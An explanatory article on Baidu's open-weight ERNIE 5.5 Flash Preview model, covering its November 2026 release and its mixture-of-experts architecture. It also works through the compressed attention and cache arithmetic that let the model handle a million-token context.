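# ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview: Baidu's open-weight model with a million-token context, and how to run it

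## What Baidu released in November 2026

ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview is a large language model from Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. It has 280 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 14 billion of them for each token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. It can take in up to 1,048,576 tokens at once. On 24 November 2026, Baidu published the model's weights (its trained parameters) under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. Developers can download them from Hugging Face or ModelScope and run the model with vLLM or SGLang, two programs for serving language models, according to ifanr's *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026).

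Developers had been able to use the model since 11 November through an API, which let them send text to Baidu's cloud and get text back. With the weights, they can run the model on their own machines and keep their text there. According to ifanr, they can also fine-tune it for a particular field by training it further on their own material, adapt it to other tools and optimise how it runs. Baidu cannot alter or withdraw a copy that somebody has already downloaded. Chinese and English outlets call such a release "open source", but "open weights" is more exact because it means that anyone may download and run the trained parameters, whether or not the training data and code are public.

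### The sequence of releases

Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, the same design at an earlier stage of training, before the Preview. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) is dated 5 November. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) puts the release on Friday, 6 November, but Baidu's own date is more authoritative.

The Preview followed on Wednesday, 11 November, according to Eastmoney's *文心5.5 Flash Preview正式发布* (2026), a one-line item from the Chinese outlet Jiemian News that cites Baidu. TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reports that Baidu opened API access the same day on Qianfan, its cloud platform for AI models, and said it planned to release the weights under Apache 2.0. Baidu released them under that licence thirteen days later.

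Reports differ by a day on when the weights appeared. ifanr gives 24 November, and TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) gives Tuesday, the same day. *Baidu、280BのMoE言語モデル「ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview」公開* (2026), from Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that tracks models people can run themselves, gives 23 November for one of the repositories. Time zones don't explain the gap, because the site uses Japanese time, which is an hour ahead of Beijing and could only make the date later. Baidu most likely created the repository on the 23rd and opened or announced it on the 24th, so the 24th is the better release date.

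### How a language model processes text

A language model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a text. The prompt "The lamp went dark so Ana changed the" is enough to show how it does this and where it uses computing resources.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens. Common words are usually one token each, and rare words are several. If each of the eight words in this prompt is one token, and the model continues with "bulb" and a full stop, the exchange takes up ten tokens. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, counting input and output together. This model's window is 1,048,576 tokens, or nearly 800,000 English words by the usual rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token. ChinaTechNews gives long documents and entire software repositories as examples of what the window is for.

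The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each adjust it. According to Baidu, ERNIE 5.5 Flash has 43 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. The parameters are the multipliers that the layers apply. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

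**Attention.** For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update the eighth token, "the", the layer compares its query with the keys of all eight tokens up to that point and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here q is the query of "the", kⱼ is the key of token j, and d is the number of entries in each of these vectors. The layer then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. If "lamp" gets a weight of 0.4, "dark" 0.3, "changed" 0.2 and the other five tokens share the remaining 0.1, the vector for "the" now holds mostly information about a lamp, darkness and a change, and "bulb" becomes a likely next token. These weights are invented, but real ones are typically just as uneven. Each layer of ERNIE 5.5 Flash has 64 attention heads, which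 do this calculation in parallel.

In this plain form, the computation attention needs grows quickly with the length of the text. Attention compares each token with itself and every token before it, so eight tokens need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 comparisons. A full window of 1,048,576 tokens needs about 550 billion in every head of every layer. ERNIE 5.5 Flash avoids most of that work, mainly by compressing distant text in most of its layers.

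**The KV cache.** The keys and values of "The", "lamp" and the rest do not change when new tokens arrive, because each token draws only on what came before it. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, therefore stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. With plain attention, the cache holds eight entries per layer after the prompt and nine once "bulb" is added. With a million tokens, it would hold a million entries in each of 43 layers, all in fast, expensive memory. Baidu lists the KV cache, the computation per token and the resources needed for long contexts among the factors it weighed in designing the model.

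The engine handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, it runs the prompt's eight tokens through the layers together, fills the cache and predicts "bulb". In decode, it runs "bulb" through the layers, adds the ninth cache entry, predicts the full stop, and continues one token at a time. Prefill keeps a graphics processor (GPU) busy because the chip can use each parameter it fetches from memory on many tokens at once. Decode does little arithmetic per fetch, so for a single user, memory speed usually limits it. Answering a question about a long contract is nearly all prefill, while writing a long program from a one-line request is nearly all decode. A model can be fast at one phase and slow at the other, so a tokens-per-second figure is hard to interpret without knowing which phase it measures.

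**Mixture of experts.** Most of the 280 billion parameters are in the feed-forward blocks. The first layer has an ordinary block, where every token uses all the parameters. Each of the other 42 layers has 512 smaller networks, called experts, plus one shared expert that all tokens use. A router scores the 512 experts for each token and sends the token through the ten with the highest scores, so the selection can differ between tokens and between layers. As a result, only 14 billion parameters are active per token, a twentieth of the total. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may be routed to any of the experts and the engine has to keep all of them accessible.

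**Number formats.** Take one parameter with the value 0.7316, somewhere among those that help turn "lamp" and "dark" into "bulb". A computer can store it more or less exactly. BF16 uses 16 bits and rounds it to about 0.7305. The usual 8-bit format, FP8, rounds it to 0.75. A 4-bit format (FP4) has only a handful of values to choose from and would round it to 0.5, though in practice small blocks of parameters share a scale factor that reduces the error. Fewer bits mean less memory and less to fetch for each token. vLLM's *Ernie (Baidu)*, a list of Baidu models that the vLLM engine can run, gives a memory figure for ERNIE 5.5 Flash in each format:

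| Format | Bits per parameter | 280 billion parameters alone | Figure listed by vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 560 GB | 688 GB |
| FP8 | 8 | 280 GB | 347 GB |
| MXFP4 (a form of FP4) | 4 | 140 GB | 200 GB |

The listed figures are higher than simple arithmetic gives, presumably because they leave room for more than the weights and because 4-bit copies of a model usually keep some parts at higher precision. The parameter count is also rounded; Baidu's *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* collection on Hugging Face shows 286 billion for Base.

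The speedup from a smaller number format depends on the model and the chip. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · MI355X · Precision Comparison* reports throughput and cost for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, a somewhat larger mixture-of-experts model, on an AMD chip. With each user getting 64 tokens per second, one GPU produced 1,573 tokens per second in FP4, at $0.26 per million tokens, and 879 in BF16, at $0.47. SemiAnalysis adds that lower precision sacrifices some accuracy. The speedup for ERNIE 5.5 Flash could well be different.

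### Base and Preview

Base is the model at the end of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Baidu trained it from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens. A model at this stage continues text, so it will probably complete the sentence about Ana's lamp well enough, but if someone types "Why did the lamp go dark?" it may just as easily add another question as give an answer. Baidu offers Base to people who want to do the later training themselves, for instance to adapt it to a specialized field, teach it to follow instructions, or compare training methods from a common starting point.

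The Preview is the first version of Base that Baidu has trained further, a step known as post-training. TechNode reports that it has the same architecture and tokenizer as Base, and that the added training aimed at coding, knowledge work and agent workflows, in which a model works through a task in many steps and uses other software along the way. According to Local Model Watch, the intended coding uses range from repairing existing codebases to building complex applications from scratch, with knowledge of the game engines Unreal Engine, Unity and Godot. It also lists 3D design, in which the model works out shapes and spatial relations from a written description. Baidu's own demonstrations were of 3D work. In one, TechNode reported, the model wrote scripts for the design program FreeCAD that turned architectural references into an editable 3D model. In another, it laid out scenes and camera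 moves in Blender, and a separate video model rendered the footage.

Base and the Preview have the same architecture, but a test score for one is weak evidence of how the other performs. Their licences also differ.

Much less is public about how Baidu got from Base to the Preview. TechNode reports the aims of the added training but not its data, methods or amount. Local Model Watch lists three research papers with the weights, but they cover parts of the design that Base already has: a way of mixing information between attention heads, the routing of tokens to experts, and ECHO, a method of training the model to predict additional tokens ahead.

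The Decoder describes four stages in how Baidu post-trained ERNIE 5.1, a closed model from earlier in the year. Baidu fine-tuned one model, then trained separate expert versions of it for code, reasoning and agent tasks. These experts are whole models, not the small networks inside a mixture-of-experts layer. A single student model then learned from all of them by writing its own answers and comparing these with the experts' output. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and it covered open-ended dialogue and creative tasks. Baidu says it added this stage because learning from teachers tends to make answers too polished and too much alike. The Preview also emphasizes code and agents, and Baidu may have reused some of this procedure, but this is a guess.

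The missing detail matters most for the context window. Baidu used sequences of up to 128K tokens in pre-training, about an eighth of the window, and states that Base "supports" a million tokens for fine-tuning and inference. The model may have had little training on inputs of that length, even though it accepts them. The news reports do not cover whether post-training included any.

The name "Preview" suggests that a finished ERNIE 5.5 Flash will follow, but there is no sign of one as of early December 2026. vLLM lists a model called "ERNIE-5.5-Flash", but it has the same 280 billion total and 14 billion active parameters as the Preview, so the short name is more likely a label for the family than a third release.

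### Baidu's record on open models

Baidu has gone back and forth on publishing its models. In mid-2025 it released the ERNIE 4.5 series, ten models with 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 license (TechNode, 2025). VentureBeat described ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu showed at its Baidu World 2025 event, as proprietary, although *Baidu’s Multimodal Bids* records that a small open-weight model for images and text, from the 4.5 series, debuted alongside it. ERNIE 5.1, derived from 5.0, followed in May 2026 with a third of the total parameters and about half the active ones, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1* (2026). The Decoder noted that Baidu did not publish the weights for 5.1 either.

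Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, had argued against open models for years. ChinaTechNews reports that Li repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap" and said that only closed systems made business sense. The phrase is second-hand and probably translated, so it reflects Li's position but may not be Li's exact wording. The same article describes the release of Base as a decisive reversal and cites unnamed industry observers, who attribute it to competition from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of open models. The competition is real, but "reversal" is too strong a word for the November 2026 release, because Baidu had already opened a model of 424 billion parameters more than a year before. The change is that Baidu has now published a model from its current generation, whereas it had earlier opened the older series and sold access to the newer one. AI companies tend to use "Flash"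 for their lighter and faster models, and if Baidu builds a larger ERNIE 5.5, it may still keep that one closed.

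## How the attention layers hold a million tokens

At 1,048,576 tokens, storing and reading every token's keys and values in every layer would take far more work than everything else the model does. ERNIE 5.5 Flash keeps an entry for every token in only six of its 43 layers, and the other 37 keep one entry per 128 tokens. If its entries are about as wide as those in DeepSeek's models, where these techniques come from, the cache for a full context window takes roughly 5 to 9 GB, compared with 185 GB for a common form of ordinary attention.

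### The cost of ordinary attention

The size of the cache follows from a short formula:

cache in bytes = 2 × H × d × b × n × L

H is the number of heads that have their own keys and values, d is how many numbers each key or value contains, b is the bytes per number, n is the number of tokens and L is the number of layers. The factor of 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. In BF16, b is 2, so each token takes 4 × H × d bytes per layer. *Virtual Head Attention* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression.

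In the original form of attention, every head has its own keys and values, which the model stores in a cache. With 64 heads of width 128, the cache takes 32,768 bytes per token in each layer, or 1.48 terabytes for a full window across 43 layers. Many models reduce this with grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several heads share one set of keys and values. With eight sets of width 128, the cache shrinks to 185 GB. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's paper on its million-token models, describes this eight-set arrangement as one of the common configurations.

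Sharing keys and values doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because each of the 64 heads still compares its own query with every key and then adds up every value. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations:

operations per new token = 4 × (number of query heads) × d × n × L

With 64 heads of width 128 and a full window, attention would take 1.48 trillion operations per token. That is more than 50 times the arithmetic for the rest of the model, whose 14 billion active parameters need about 28 billion operations per token.

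Reading the cache is also slow. According to Xiaomi, which develops the MiMo models, decode time is proportional to how much parameter and cache data the chip reads, and in long texts the cache can be far larger than the parameters. With 14 billion active parameters at one byte each, the chip reads 14 GB of parameters for every token it generates for a single user. The GQA cache would add 185 GB.

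### The 37 compressed layers

Baidu reasons that most layers need only a coarse view of much earlier text, so it gives one layer in seven access to individual tokens throughout the text. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports 37 layers with Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) and six with Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA) in *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026). These counts suggest a repeating pattern of six HCA layers and one MLA layer, with one HCA layer left over.

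Suppose "The lamp went dark so Ana changed the" now ends a manuscript that fills the window, and the only mention of the lamp's 40-watt bulb is at token 300,000. To continue with "40-watt bulb", the model has to use a detail from about 750,000 tokens earlier.

In an HCA layer, the final "the" cannot read token 300,000 directly. It can read one entry that stands for tokens 299,905 to 300,032. *DeepSeek-V4*, which introduced HCA, explains how a layer builds such an entry. For each token j in the block, the layer computes a candidate entry Cⱼ and a set of scores Zⱼ, both lists of 512 numbers in DeepSeek's models. It then takes a weighted average over the 128 tokens:

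entry = Σⱼ Sⱼ ⊙ Cⱼ, where Sⱼ = exp(Zⱼ + Bⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(Zᵢ + Bᵢ)

Bⱼ is a learned adjustment for the token's place in the block, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Each of the 512 numbers has its own weights. In an invented example, the first number might take 90 percent of its content from "40" and the second 80 percent from "bulb". An entry can therefore preserve information from several tokens better than it could with a single set of weights for the whole block.

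The entry still cannot preserve everything, because the block's candidates contain 128 × 512 = 65,536 numbers and the entry has only 512. A layer can learn to keep what usually matters, such as the topic of a passage or the people in it, but it builds the entry long before the question about the bulb appears. If the block also contains a phone number, two names and a date, the wattage may be lost.

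The query then attends to all 8,192 entries with no selection step. In DeepSeek's version, each entry serves as both key and value, and all heads share it. Baidu gives its HCA heads the same width of 512 and says these layers can handle that width because the sequence they read is 128 times shorter.

HCA's compressed entries can also miss the most recent tokens. A token can only read what came before it, so it cannot use the entry for a block that is still filling up. With these entries alone, "the" might be unable to read "Ana changed", right before it. So each HCA layer also keeps a short window of recent tokens uncompressed. In DeepSeek-V4 this window is 128 tokens long, just enough to cover the current token and up to 127 earlier ones in its block. Baidu describes its window as short but doesn't give the length.

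### The six layers that keep every token

An MLA layer keeps a separate cache entry for each token and saves memory by shrinking the entries instead of merging them. Each entry is one compact vector, called the latent, from which the layer could reconstruct the keys and values of all 64 heads. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) traces the method to DeepSeek-V2.

Reconstructing a million keys for every new token would be slow, but a rearrangement avoids it. If c is a token's latent and U is the matrix that would turn it into a key for one head, the comparison with a query q is

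q · (U c) = (Uᵀ q) · c

The engine can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored latents. A similar step on the output side handles the values. Storing latents instead of full keys and values makes token-level access practical. Baidu's MLA heads each use 256 numbers per token for keys and another 256 for values, and storing these in full for 64 heads in each of six layers would take 412 GB at a full window.

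Comparing the query with every latent would still take a lot of arithmetic, so these layers use DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes as the only architectural change from that model's predecessor. DeepSeek added it to an existing MLA model through continued training. DSA first runs a small scoring component, the indexer, over the earlier tokens:

score of token s for query t = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · max(0, qₜⱼ · kₛ)

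The indexer has several heads j, each with its own query qₜⱼ and weight wₜⱼ. Every earlier token has a single indexer key kₛ, much smaller than its main entry. Suppose two heads have weights 0.7 and 0.3, and their comparisons with the token "40" give 2.0 and −1.0 respectively. The negative result counts as zero, so the token's score is 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.4. A token from an unrelated scene, with results of −0.5 and 0.4, scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The layer keeps the k tokens with the highest scores and computes full attention only on those.

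Baidu doesn't state its k. *ADIndex* (2026), a paper on reducing the indexer's computation, uses 2,048 in its experiments. At that setting, "40" would need to rank in the top 0.2 percent of a full window to be selected. If it does, the layer reads its entry unmerged with its neighbours, and the later HCA layers carry the information forward in the vector for "the".

An MLA layer can therefore miss a token that the indexer ranks too low. It can also run out of slots, for instance when asked to count every mention of a lamp in a manuscript that mentions one 5,000 times. Baidu reports that its sparse layers match dense attention in pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token, and train substantially faster. That is reassuring for ordinary text, but most tokens can be predicted from nearby text, so average loss is a poor measure of how well the model recalls one detail from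 750,000 tokens back. The indexer also chose from at most about 131,000 positions during pre-training.

Six layers also limit how many exact lookups ERNIE can do in sequence. If one line gives the lamp's model number and another gives the bulb for that model, the second lookup depends on the first. The limit isn't strict, because ERNIE may already have combined the two facts while processing earlier tokens, and it can write down intermediate results.

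### The cache in entries and bytes

Keeping every token in all 43 layers would take 43 × 1,048,576 = 45.1 million entries. The hybrid needs far fewer:

6 × 1,048,576 + 37 × 8,192 = 6,291,456 + 303,104 = 6,594,560

That is 6.8 times fewer entries, not counting the recent-token windows. The MLA layers hold 95 percent of the entries. All 37 HCA layers together hold less than a third as many as one MLA layer, so the size of the cache depends almost entirely on the number of MLA layers. Converting one more HCA layer to MLA would add about 16 percent to the cache.

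Converting entries to bytes requires knowing their widths. Baidu's description of the architecture gives a width of 512 for the HCA heads but none for the MLA latent or the indexer keys. The table below assumes 576 numbers per MLA entry, as in DeepSeek's models. This fits the 1.12 KB per token and layer that Ding and colleagues list for MLA in BF16. The table assumes a width of 128 for the indexer keys, as in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is nearly the same size as ERNIE 5.5 Flash. Each token adds one indexer key per layer, which all indexer heads share, as *AttentionIndex* (2026) explains. The table also assumes a window of 128 tokens and that each HCA entry serves as both key and value.

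The last column uses DeepSeek-V4's number formats. DeepSeek-V4 stores each entry in FP8, except for the 64 numbers that encode the token's position, which it stores in BF16. It runs the indexer in FP4.

| Part of the cache | Entries | Numbers per entry | All in BF16 | DeepSeek-V4's formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA, 6 layers | 6,291,456 | 576 (assumed) | 7.25 GB | 4.03 GB |
| Indexer keys, 6 layers | 6,291,456 | 128 (assumed) | 1.61 GB | 0.40 GB |
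| HCA, 37 layers | 303,104 | 512 | 0.31 GB | 0.17 GB |
| Recent-token windows, 37 layers | 4,736 (assumed) | 512 | 0.005 GB | 0.003 GB |
| Total | | | 9.17 GB | 4.61 GB |

These figures are for one request that fills the window, and ten at once would need ten times as much memory. One request's cache is small compared with the weights, even if the weights are in a 4-bit format. The most uncertain input is the MLA width. Every 64 numbers added or removed per entry would change the BF16 total by 0.8 GB. If Baidu stores separate keys and values in the HCA layers, the total rises by only 0.3 GB.

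The count of 6.6 million entries leaves out the indexer's keys, which in BF16 take five times as much memory as all the HCA layers combined. Dense MLA in all 43 layers would need no indexer, but it would take 51.9 GB, 5.7 times as much as the hybrid with its indexer keys included.

This arithmetic can be checked against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the model has 21 layers with an indexer and 20 that read a cache compressed 128 to 1. The indexer layers use Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), which keeps one entry per four tokens. The same calculation gives 5.7 million entries and 3.6 GB, or 2.0 percent of the 185 GB for GQA. *DeepSeek-V4* reports approximately 2 percent of that baseline for its models. ERNIE 5.5 Flash comes to 2.5 percent by this method, so its cache is somewhat larger than that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its closest counterpart.

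DeepSeek has since reduced its own cache further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has headings on reusing keys, values and indexes across layers, a hierarchical indexer and an FP4 main cache. In *DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash*, the blogger zartbot (2026) describes another fourfold compression, to "890B". This most likely means 890 bytes per token, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs about 3,450 by the calculation above. ERNIE 5.5 Flash needs about 4,400 bytes per token in the same formats as DeepSeek-V4, or 8,700 in BF16. Its cache is smaller than that of ordinary attention, but not the smallest available in late 2026.

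A mixed cache also makes the inference engine more complicated. HCA layers add one entry per 128 tokens, so the engine must hold the unfinished block in a buffer. MLA layers add an entry for every token, and the windows discard old tokens as new ones arrive. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that such a mixture breaks the assumptions of PagedAttention, a standard method of managing cache memory in equal blocks. DeepSeek built a separate fixed-size store for the windows and unfinished blocks, and adapted its attention code to the rest of the cache.

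### What still grows with the length of the text

Baidu states that the computation per query for core attention in the MLA layers "stays constant as the context grows". This is correct once the text is longer than k tokens, because the layer then computes full attention on k entries whether the text has ten thousand tokens or a million.

To find those entries, however, the indexer scores the entire preceding text independently for each query, as *ADIndex* points out. Its work per new token grows in proportion to the length of the text, and its work over a whole prompt grows with the square of the length. During prefill, each indexer head therefore makes as many comparisons as a head of plain attention would. The HCA layers read every compressed entry, so their work also grows with the text, though 128 times more slowly than plain attention's would.

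The table shows the estimated number of operations needed to decode one new token, assuming k = 2,048, the cache widths above, and an indexer with 64 heads of width 128, like DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

| Billions of operations per new token | 8,192 tokens | 131,072 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core attention, 6 MLA layers | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Indexer, 6 MLA layers | 0.8 | 12.9 | 103.1 |
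| HCA, 37 layers | 0.9 | 5.6 | 40.3 |
| Total | 3.4 | 20.2 | 145.1 |
| Ordinary attention in all 43 layers | 11.5 | 184.7 | 1,477.5 |

On these assumptions, the indexer does more arithmetic than the core attention beyond about 17,000 tokens, and 60 times as much at a full window. These figures depend heavily on the number of indexer heads, which Baidu doesn't state. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) gives four as typical, which would lower the indexer's work at a full window to 6.4 billion operations and move the crossover to about 280,000 tokens. Indexer operations are also less demanding than others because they can run in FP8 or FP4. Even so, the indexer's work grows with context length, so "constant" describes only the core attention.

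The wide HCA heads need substantial compute at full length, although Baidu says they add little. At 131,072 tokens, roughly the longest input in pre-training, the 37 HCA layers need 5.6 billion operations, compared with 28 billion for the model's active parameters. At a million tokens, the HCA layers need 40 billion, more than the active parameters.

Memory traffic falls more than arithmetic does. For each new token, the six MLA layers read 2,048 entries each, about 14 MB in total in BF16, out of the 7.25 GB they store. The indexer reads all its keys and the HCA layers read all their entries, so the total is about 1.9 GB per token. The GQA cache would require reading 185 GB, and the active parameters take up 14 GB in FP8. For a single user, even at a full window, reading the parameters should again take longer than reading the cache.

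Several groups are trying to reduce the computation the search requires. *HISA* (2026) replaces the indexer's search with a hierarchical one and leaves the attention after it unchanged. *AttentionIndex* uses an inverted-file index, which sorts items into groups so that a search can skip most of them. Such methods may miss tokens that a full search would find, so *AttentionIndex* measures recall, the share of the full search's top k that the faster method also finds. Baidu describes no such shortcut for ERNIE 5.5 Flash.

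### Why Baidu chose MLA over Compressed Sparse Attention

Baidu took HCA from DeepSeek-V4 but not CSA, the type of layer DeepSeek pairs with it. A CSA layer compresses the text fourfold, then uses an indexer to select some of the compressed entries (512 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Baidu instead used a few layers of the kind found in the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, which combine MLA with an indexer over individual tokens. Baidu reports that HCA with MLA outperformed HCA with CSA in pre-training comparisons at a similar cache size.

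A CSA layer holds a quarter as many entries as an MLA layer, so six MLA layers correspond to 24 CSA layers under the same budget. In a 43-layer model, the alternative would be about 24 CSA and 19 HCA layers, close to what DeepSeek-V4-Flash has. The indexers would also do equal work, since 24 layers with n/4 keys each have as many keys in total as six layers with n each. If MLA selects 2,048 tokens per layer and CSA selects 512 entries, the core attention would read 12,288 entries in total in both cases.

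The same resources can support either a few layers with exact access or many layers with slightly blurred access. An MLA layer can retrieve "40" separately from its neighbours, whereas a CSA layer retrieves an entry that mixes them together. In DeepSeek's version, each entry draws on eight tokens because consecutive entries overlap. But 24 layers give the model more opportunities to look something up, use the result and look again. Which matters more has to be tested, and it may depend on the task.

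Baidu's answer is hard to assess because it includes no figures. Baidu doesn't state the size of the models it compared, how long it trained them, the length of the inputs, whether it measured loss or test scores, how large the difference was, or whether the result held over repeated runs. Baidu made the comparison in pre-training, on inputs much shorter than the full window, so it doesn't show which design is better at a million tokens. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash on sequences of up to a million tokens.

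Other results from Baidu researchers are less favourable to MLA. Ding and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens each, and MLA had the lowest average score of five attention designs at every size. It did better in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, averaging 49.66 percent, ahead of GQA at 47.76 and slightly behind the group's own method at 50.36. These models used one attention design throughout, with no HCA layers, so the results do not contradict Baidu's comparison, but they suggest that MLA's advantage depends on scale and the rest of the architecture.

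### Low-Rank Gated Attention

After a head has computed its weighted sum, every attention layer in ERNIE 5.5 Flash multiplies the result by a gate. *Gated Sparse Attention* summarises the general method, which Qiu and colleagues developed in 2025:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W)

Y is the output of attention, X is the input that controls the gate, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 suppresses that part of the output, and a gate near 1 lets it through.

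The gate addresses a side effect of attention weights always adding up to 1. Even when a head finds nothing relevant, its weight must go somewhere, and it often goes to the first token. Qiu and colleagues found that gating reduced the first token's share of attention from 47 percent to under 5 percent. Their gates averaged about 0.12, so they usually suppressed most of the output. Gating also kept training stable at higher learning rates. DeepSeek-V4 handles the same problem with an extra learned term in the denominator of the attention formula, which lets the weights add up to less than 1.

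The gate's input, X, is normally the layer's full vector for the token, which has 4,096 numbers. Baidu instead uses the compressed query that each attention layer already computes. It has a quarter as many numbers, so W has 75 percent fewer parameters.

The narrower input could save about 4 billion parameters across all 43 layers, in a model with 14 billion active per token, if the gate acts on every number in the output. An HCA layer with 64 heads of width 512 would then need 32,768 gate values. Computing them from 4,096 numbers takes 134 million parameters, compared with 34 million from 1,024 numbers. With a single gate per head, which is also possible, the saving would be trivial. Baidu says its ablations, tests that change one component at a time, also showed better performance with the narrower input, but it gives no numbers.

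### Virtual Head Attention

The other addition lets the 64 heads share information after each has finished its own calculation. Ding and colleagues at Baidu and Peking University describe it in a full paper, *Virtual Head Attention* (VHA). They wanted to shrink the cache of GQA models without losing quality, so they reduced the key-value heads to two, halved the number of query heads, and added two steps to make up for the loss.

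The first step, Premix, acts before attention. It multiplies each query by a learned matrix, one for each of the two key-value heads, so that every physical query head yields two "virtual" ones:

Q̃ᵢ,g = Qᵢ W_g

The second, Postmix, acts on the outputs of the heads:

Y′ = (I + B Aᵀ) Y

Y holds one row per head. The identity matrix I passes every head's output through unchanged, and B Aᵀ adds a little of the other heads' outputs. With two heads, B = (0.5, 0) and A = (0, 0.6), the first head's output gains 0.3 times the second's, and the second is unchanged. A and B have only r columns each, so they can express only a few patterns of mixing. B starts at zero, and the model learns during training how much to mix.

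To find out which step mattered, Ding and colleagues trained versions with each one removed. The scores are average accuracy in percent over eight multiple-choice tests:

| Version | Cache per token and layer | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA with 8 key-value heads | 4 KB | 54.09 | 56.90 |
| Reduced heads, neither step | 1 KB | 52.38 | – |
| Premix only | 1 KB | 53.31 | 56.62 |
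| Postmix only | 1 KB | 53.95 | 57.22 |
| Both (VHA) | 1 KB | 54.50 | 57.71 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, cutting the heads lowered the score by 1.71 points, and using both steps more than made up for that loss with a quarter of the cache. Postmix helped more than Premix at both sizes. Wider mixing lowered accuracy from 54.50 with r = 4 to 54.24 with r = 32 and 54.15 with r = 128, even though training loss improved. Adding a non-linear function to both steps lowered the score to 53.67.

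Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. When Ding and colleagues repeated a comparison at 0.6 billion parameters, GQA's score varied by 0.34 points around 50.00 over three runs, and VHA averaged 50.40 over four. The recovery from the reduced shape is much larger than that variation, but VHA's lead of 0.41 points over the GQA baseline at 1.7 billion parameters is only slightly larger, and its lead at 8 billion was just 0.05. The clearest gain came in a separate long-text comparison, where a VHA model averaged 84.4 on the RULER test at lengths of 8K to 128K tokens and a matched GQA model averaged 73.0.

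ERNIE 5.5 Flash appears to use Postmix but not Premix. Baidu describes a low-rank step that mixes heads after attention, with an identity connection, which matches Postmix. Baidu does not mention Premix, which was designed for GQA with two key-value heads, while ERNIE uses MLA and HCA layers. The paper's cache savings don't apply to ERNIE, because MLA and HCA already determine how much it caches.

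The two versions also run differently. In the paper, both steps are linear, so after training the engine can fold them into the adjacent matrices without adding any computation. Baidu says ERNIE's mixing step runs inside the attention code with negligible overhead. The gate may explain the difference. If the gate comes between the mixing step and the output matrix, the engine can't merge that step and the matrix in advance, because the gate's values change with every token.

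The closest published evidence for ERNIE's version is the Postmix-only row, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 1.57 points higher than the same model without either step. Those models had two sets of keys and values. In an MLA layer, all 64 heads read the same latent, and in DeepSeek's form of HCA they also share each entry. Mixing their outputs might therefore help more, or it might help less if the heads have less to exchange. Baidu says the step improves training quality in ERNIE 5.5 Flash but has not published a comparison with and without it.

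## How well the model uses long inputs

The compressed cache makes a million-token input affordable, but the model may still answer worse at that length than at a tenth of it. The context window is only the length the model accepts. The reliable length is the longest input at which the answers are still about as good as on short ones. One way to define it is as the largest L for which

accuracy at length L ≥ 0.95 × accuracy on a short input

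The 0.95 threshold is a choice. It means that a model that gets 90 percent of questions right on 8,000 tokens has to stay at or above 85.5 percent as inputs get longer. The reliable length also depends on the task. A model might find a phone number in 500,000 tokens but mix up two similar contracts in 100,000. The Preview's published score on long documents comes from a test whose inputs probably average about 100,000 tokens, far short of the full million-token window.

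### From 128K to a million tokens

智东西 reports that Baidu raised the training length in steps to 128K tokens, so only part of the 33.5 trillion training tokens came in sequences that long. The Base model had no later training, so it cannot have been trained on million-token inputs. Its support for them must come from the model's design or from a setting that Baidu changed after training.

ChinaTechNews reports that the context window expands to a million tokens after domain-specific fine-tuning. Baidu, the more authoritative source, describes fine-tuning as one use of the long window, not a requirement for it.

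The usual obstacle to a longer window is the way a model marks positions. Most current models, probably including this one, rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the comparison between a query and a key depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Some pairs rotate quickly and others very slowly. A pair that rotates by 0.00001 radians per token covers 1.3 radians over 131,072 tokens, which is less than a quarter of a circle. Over 1,048,576 tokens it covers 10.5 radians, or more than one and a half circles. Training only on the shorter range leaves out most of those angles, so the model's behaviour there is hard to predict.

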